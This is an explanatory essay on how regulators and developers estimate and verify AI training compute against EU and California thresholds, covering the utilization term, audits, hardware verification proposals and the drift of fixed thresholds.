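The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers two ways to estimate training compute. One is the formula 6 × parameters × training tokens, or a similar count of operations from the model's design. The other starts from the hardware:

**C = N × L × H × U**

C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds and H a chip's peak speed. U is the "average percentage of GPU utilisation" that the developer achieved or expects to achieve during that time.

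The Commission doesn't define GPU utilization further in the annex that contains the formula. nvidia-smi displays the busy rate under that name, but using it in the formula would give the wrong answer. The formula produces a number of operations only if U is the share of peak operations that the chips performed. The Commission also lets developers leave out operations they repeat to save memory, which MFU excludes too. So U should be MFU, or something very close to it.

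Suppose a developer trains a model on 5,000 H100s for 100 days, using 16-bit numbers. At peak speed, the chips could do 4.3 × 10^25 operations in that time. Another developer uses 50,000 H100s for the same time. For each developer, the estimates below differ only in utilization (U).

| Assumed utilization | 5,000 H100s | Above the EU threshold? | 50,000 H100s | Above California's? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
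| 11% (the figure reported for xAI) | 4.7 × 10^24 | No | 4.7 × 10^25 | No |
| 40% (a good MFU) | 1.7 × 10^25 | Yes | 1.7 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 95% (a busy rate used by mistake) | 4.1 × 10^25 | Yes | 4.1 × 10^26 | Yes |

Each run crosses its threshold at an MFU of about 23%. An outsider who knew the exact number of chips and dates would still have to guess whether the model had crossed the threshold.

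The European Commission accepts any estimation method as long as the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%, and it expects developers to document their assumptions. If the true MFU is 40%, an assumed value between 31% and 57% stays within that margin, but an assumed value of 11% does not.

The Commission's worked examples assume 50% utilization, which gives 6.5 × 10^23 operations for a language model trained for 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s. That assumption satisfies the Commission's margin only if the true figure is between 35% and 65%. Google's PaLM and Meta's largest Llama 3 model fall within that range, but Reflection's Beam does not, at 21% during smooth running and 13% from start to finish. The Commission chose 50% to illustrate the arithmetic, not as a default, and a developer who copied it for a sparse model or for reinforcement learning would report far too much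 compute.

Mixing number formats can cause a further error of a factor of two. The Commission wants all operations counted equally whatever their precision, but peak performance (H) and utilization (U) still have to refer to the same format. In the example, a developer who combined an MFU of 11% measured against the H100's 16-bit peak with its 8-bit peak would get 9.4 × 10^24, which is just short of the EU threshold and twice the correct figure.

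Most developers can avoid these problems by using the design-based method instead, since they know their own parameter and token counts. But its formula can be misapplied to sparse models. The Commission offers it for "some dense" language models and defines P as the total number of parameters. Beam, a sparse model, has 501.3 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion per token. The formula gives 7.2 × 10^25 operations using the total, well above the EU threshold, and 3.3 × 10^24 using the per-token count, well below it.

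### When the utilization term decides the outcome

A developer that wants an estimate before training ends, when its plans may still change, has to use the hardware formula, or at least an expected utilization. The formula is also convenient for training that doesn't make a fixed number of passes through a fixed text. Reinforcement learning is the main example, and Beam shows how much can depend on it.

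Reflection used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks of reinforcement learning. If they were GB300s like those in the main run, they could have done 5.7 × 10^25 operations at their 16-bit peak. Denain and Wu's range for MFU in reinforcement learning is 5% to 20%. Adding the 3.3 × 10^24 operations of the main run gives a total of

- 6.2 × 10^24 operations at an MFU of 5%
- 1.5 × 10^25 operations at an MFU of 20%.

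The total passes 10^25 operations at about 12% utilization, roughly the middle of the range. Reflection can count the operations from its own logs, but a regulator with only the published chip counts could not tell which EU rules apply to the model.

This calculation counts the operations the model used to generate its attempts, as the Commission's guidance appears to require. Developers have to include the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data they discarded. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The total excludes compute used for public synthetic data, safety evaluations, training separate reward models, and research that contributes only through what people learn from it.

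That last exclusion makes it harder to estimate training compute from a lab's electricity use or GPU-hours. Final training runs accounted for about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and much of the rest probably falls under the exclusion. Even a perfect utilization figure for the whole fleet would not give the quantity the law requires, because someone would first have to separate the excluded jobs from the rest.

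A technical standard could settle what U means and which jobs count. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study published by the European Commission's research center, points to the need for standardized methods, especially for complex model designs. Such a standard may take a while. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not yet even requested standards for general-purpose models.

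### Looking for one training run in world totals

A regulator might hope to notice an unreported training run in worldwide figures for chip use. The largest run of known size took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Doing that in 90 days at an MFU of 40%, with 16-bit numbers, takes

5 × 10^26 / (7.78 million seconds × 989 trillion × 40%) ≈ 163,000 H100s.

If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and the run would have used 1% of them. Sales should pass 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. If installation takes one or two quarters, 32 to 40 million of those would be running by then, and the run would use an even smaller share.

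| Compared with | H100-equivalents | Share that the run would use |
|---|---|---|
| All chips running, end of 2025 | 16 million | 1.0% |
| All chips running, end of 2026 (extrapolated) | 32–40 million | 0.4–0.5% |
| OpenAI's chips, December 2025 | 1.74 million | 9% |
| SpaceXAI's chips, December 2025 | 615,000 | 26% |
| Colossus 1, February 2025 | 200,000 | 81% |
| Colossus 2, 2026 | 1.5 million | 11% |

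Nobody measures the world's chip use to within half a percentage point, and Epoch AI's sales estimates alone are uncertain by about a factor of two. At the current growth rate, the world also adds as many chips in two days as the run would occupy for three months. The run wouldn't change worldwide utilization if the developer took its chips from other experiments, only if they had been idle before.

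Figures for one company are less useful than the table suggests. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the size of OpenAI's fleet is more than 900,000 H100-equivalents wide, nearly six times the size of the run. Epoch AI also points out that a lab with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-scale runs at once. GPT-4 was above the EU's threshold.

Overseers have to look at individual data centers to find a particular training run, but they can use world totals to estimate how many organizations could attempt a run of a given size and to see whether export controls change where chips end up.

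### What outsiders and operators can see at a site

Until recently, a run of this size would have filled the largest data center in the world. The largest site in Epoch AI's data had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, 200,000 in February 2025 and 300,000 in June 2025. Monitoring the few largest sites therefore covered every building that could hold such a run. This is no longer true, since Colossus 2 could hold nine such runs.

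The sources of evidence about a site differ in what they reveal:

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Buildings, cooling equipment, progress of construction | Which chips are inside, whether they work | Anyone who buys the images |
| Permits | Planned power, generators, owner | Whether the owner builds everything, who the user is | Local authorities, often the public |
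| Electricity use over time | How heavily the site as a whole works | What kind of work it does | Utility and operator |
| Rental records | Who rented how many chips, for how long | What the customer did with them | Cloud company |
| Scheduler and monitoring records | Size, length and activity of each job | The purpose of a job, unless its owner declares it | Operator, sometimes only the customer |

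The first two rows are enough to set an upper limit on what a site can do. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, or about 105,000 H100-equivalents. Even at peak speed, these chips would take 56 days to perform 5 × 10^26 operations with 16-bit numbers, and at 40% of peak they would take 139 days. A government worried about a run of that size at Horinger therefore knows it would have months to find out more.

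Such limits are now nearly useless for the largest sites. At 40% MFU, Colossus 2 would pass California's threshold in about two days and the EU's in under five hours. Its size shows only that its users could train a model covered by either law, which was already clear.

Electricity data can reveal more, especially at a site that was partly idle. Suppose 160,000 of a site's 200,000 chips are idle and draw 20% of their operating power. When a run starts on all of them, the site's power use nearly triples. At a site with 1.5 million chips, the same change would raise power use by 9%, which an inspector could easily mistake for a week of heavy chatbot traffic. If the chips had been serving customers until the run began, power use might hardly change.

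Steady power use isn't proof of training, because operators now fill the quiet hours of their online services with other work. Reinforcement learning also makes training look more like serving, since it consists largely of inference. Inspectors who classify jobs by how they load the chip will therefore find it harder than they would have a few years ago to tell a training run from a busy service.

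Rental records are cruder, but they can rule customers out. An H100 running at its 8-bit peak would take 1.4 million hours to do 10^25 operations, the EU threshold. At the one-year rental price of March 2026, $2.35 an hour, this would cost $3.3 million. A cloud company can therefore tell from its invoices that a customer who spent less than that on H100s did not reach the threshold with them, whatever the customer's MFU was. For California's threshold, the cutoff is $33 million. A realistic run at 40% of the 16-bit peak would cost five times as much in each case, so many customers who spent more than the cutoff would still not have reached the threshold. But the company could exclude most of its customers from further checks without looking at their work.

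The owner of a site often isn't the developer, as at Colossus 1, so a rule that requires only owners to report on models would often apply to the wrong company. Someone has to link the owner's records to the developer's, and a cloud company sees only the part of a customer's computing that it sells.

### Proposals for verifying workloads

Erben and colleagues distinguish verifying declared training runs from searching for undeclared ones. Verifying declared runs is much easier because the developer has already reported a figure, and the regulator only needs to test it.

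Asking for both of the Commission's estimates would be a simple test. If the developer reports the number of chips, their peak speed and the length of the run, along with the parameters per token and the tokens, the regulator can calculate the implied utilization:

U = (6 × active parameters × tokens) / (N × L × H)

The result for Beam is 13%, which Reflection's account of crashes and restarts explains. A result of 2% would suggest that the developer left out some of the chips' other work or that the run went badly, while 90% would suggest that some of the chips are missing from the report. Either way, the regulator would know what to ask next. The test needs no new technology, and the Commission already has the legal power to request the inputs. Its weakness is that the developer supplies all the numbers.

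An auditor can then compare those numbers with other parties' records. A cloud company's invoices can confirm N and L, and a utility's meter readings can show whether a site's utilization was as high as the developer claims. When the developer owns its data center, fewer independent records exist, and the auditor would have to inspect the scheduler's logs on site.

More ambitious proposals would let an inspector check what the chips computed. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the run, and an inspector could repeat short stretches of it to check that one snapshot leads to the next. This would confirm that the declared training produced the declared model. Small differences in rounding and timing add up on large clusters and make it hard to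 repeat a calculation exactly, so the inspector has to decide how much deviation to accept.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) compare a wider set of methods for verifying agreements between governments that don't trust each other, covering work on thousands of advanced chips. They describe six largely independent layers, so that the failure of one would not defeat the whole system. One layer is security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example through protection for whistleblowers. They think that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but that much of the technology still has to be built or tested against determined opponents.

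| Method | What it measures | Who would do it | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two declared estimates | Implied utilization | Regulator | Usable now |
| Comparing declarations with invoices and meters | Chip-hours, electricity | Regulator, with cloud companies and utilities | Records exist; regulators have little practice |
| Inspecting internal records | Jobs, training compute, research compute | Independent auditor | Tried in 2026, by invitation |
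| Repeating parts of a run | Whether the declared training produced the model | Auditor with its own chips | Research |
| Monitoring devices or features in the chip | Activity of individual chips | Chipmakers, inspectors | Mostly unbuilt or untested |

The third row refers to METR's assessment of Anthropic, which concerned the pace of research, not legal compliance. But it shows that an outside group can examine a leading developer's compute records in detail. For rules within one country, this kind of audit is probably the most promising of the five methods over the next few years, because it depends on records that already exist and a court can punish a company for falsifying them. Rival governments have no such court between them, so the proposals for that case rely heavily on hardware.

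None of the methods helps much with chips that inspectors don't know about, so they all depend on a reasonably complete record of where chips are.

### Confidentiality and cost

Developers have good reasons to keep utilization data secret. If OpenAI had published weekly reports on its GPU use when it restricted Astra to more secure systems, a rival would have learned that something had happened to OpenAI's most advanced model. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) also reveals how good a company's engineers are, and a sudden change in it can reveal a new training method.

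Defenders of reporting can reply that a regulator needs much less than this. To apply a threshold, it needs the total for each model, perhaps only as a range, and can wait until the run is over. Defenders can also point out that the European Commission is legally bound to protect trade secrets it obtains in its supervision, and that Anthropic let METR see data that it would not publish.

The same case shows a drawback of secrecy, since other researchers can't check METR's conclusion without the redacted evidence. The public would have to trust the auditor, and the auditor would hold information that thieves and foreign governments want. Reporting totals late and in broad ranges reduces that danger but makes the reports less useful for stopping a run that is still in progress. This tradeoff seems acceptable for a threshold that triggers paperwork, but not for a limit that nobody may exceed.

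Cost is a weak objection to record-keeping but a stronger one to monitoring hardware. Developers and cloud companies already log jobs to send bills and find faults. Repeating parts of a run would also be fairly cheap. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations takes about 350 million H100-hours, worth $825 million at $2.35 an hour, so an inspector could repeat a thousandth of it for less than $1 million, plus the salaries of qualified staff. If monitoring devices added 1% to the $76,000 upfront cost of a GPU and its share of the building, a 1-gigawatt data center would cost $380 million more, and the owner would also worry about faults and slower networks.

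The fixed costs of accounting for compute would burden smaller developers most. California and New York address this with a revenue test, imposing the heavier duties only on companies that can easily pay someone to do the accounting. The EU's systemic-risk threshold has no revenue test, so it also covers a small company that trains one large model.

### More models above the line

A fixed threshold covers more models every year. In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), researchers combined trends in investment, chip prices, the length of training runs and the number of models released to project how many would pass each line. The first model they estimated to be above 10^26 operations was Grok 3, from February 2025. They projected the following totals, counting only notable models:

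| Scenario | Above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | Above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off | 10 | 61 |
| Median: trends continue | 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms and spreads | 80 | 528 |

A regulator could face more models than these figures include, because Epoch AI counts a base model and everything trained on top of it as one. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are a single model in its count, but they might be two under a law. The forecast is also difficult to check, because developers of closed models have published little about their training since early 2025. For the same reason, outsiders often can't tell which models a legal threshold covers.

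The EU's threshold is ten times lower and dates from 2023. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), while other criteria for systemic risk had become a lower priority. As of early December, the threshold still seems to be 10^25.

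The threshold would have to rise quickly to stay in the same proportion to the largest training runs. In Epoch AI's median scenario, training compute grows 4.6-fold a year, or about 97-fold in three years. At that rate, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would need to be about 10^27 FLOP in 2026.

But a higher threshold would also exempt capable models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train, so raising the EU's threshold to California's level would probably exclude it. Kimi K2 Thinking is already below the EU's current threshold, although its time horizon is much longer than that of GPT-4, which is above it. Better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, so more capable models can fall below a fixed threshold, while larger training runs keep increasing the number of models above it. Moving the threshold in either direction makes one of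 these problems worse.

### Capability that comes from inference

Growth in inference causes a different difficulty. A reasoning model becomes more capable when it works on a problem for longer. Those operations happen after training, so a developer can improve its model's results for users without adding to the total that the law counts.

Counting inference as well would not fix this. If a model with 32 billion active parameters had processed all of Google's 3,200 trillion tokens in May 2026 without any caching, it would have required 2 × 10^26 operations that month. The real figure could be much lower or higher. Almost any threshold on total inference would catch a popular but harmless summarizing tool and miss a dangerous model with a handful of users. Inference also makes training harder to find at a site, because a growing share of large clusters is busy serving customers at any time.

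Defenders of training thresholds mostly accept these points but answer that a threshold is a filter, which regulators use to pick out models whose dangers should be evaluated more closely. For that purpose, compute has advantages over any benchmark. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and it leaves records with chipmakers, cloud companies and utilities. It also still correlates with capability on average. The laws allow some corrections too. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk, and can accept a developer's argument that a model above that threshold isn't one. California's technology department must review the state's definitions every year, starting in 2027.

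This is a reasonable defense of the existing laws, which ask developers for notices, plans and incident reports. A compute threshold that misses a few capable models does limited harm if regulators can add them by hand. The defense is less convincing for proposals to forbid training above a certain amount of compute, because the threshold would then have to separate safe models from dangerous ones. Morrison Foerster notes that New York's lawmakers have already replaced the compute-based definition of a "large frontier developer" with a revenue test, although compute still determines which models the law covers.

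The alternative is to set limits on capability itself. OpenAI's leaders proposed that labs agree on such limits and show adequate safeguards before passing each one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that using it would push labs toward more reinforcement learning.

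A limit on perplexity would not need a utilization figure, since an evaluator could test the finished model directly. But Kaplan's last objection would still matter to anyone who monitors compute. If a capability limit pushed labs further toward reinforcement learning, utilization (the U in the Commission's formula) would become harder to estimate for a growing share of a model's training.
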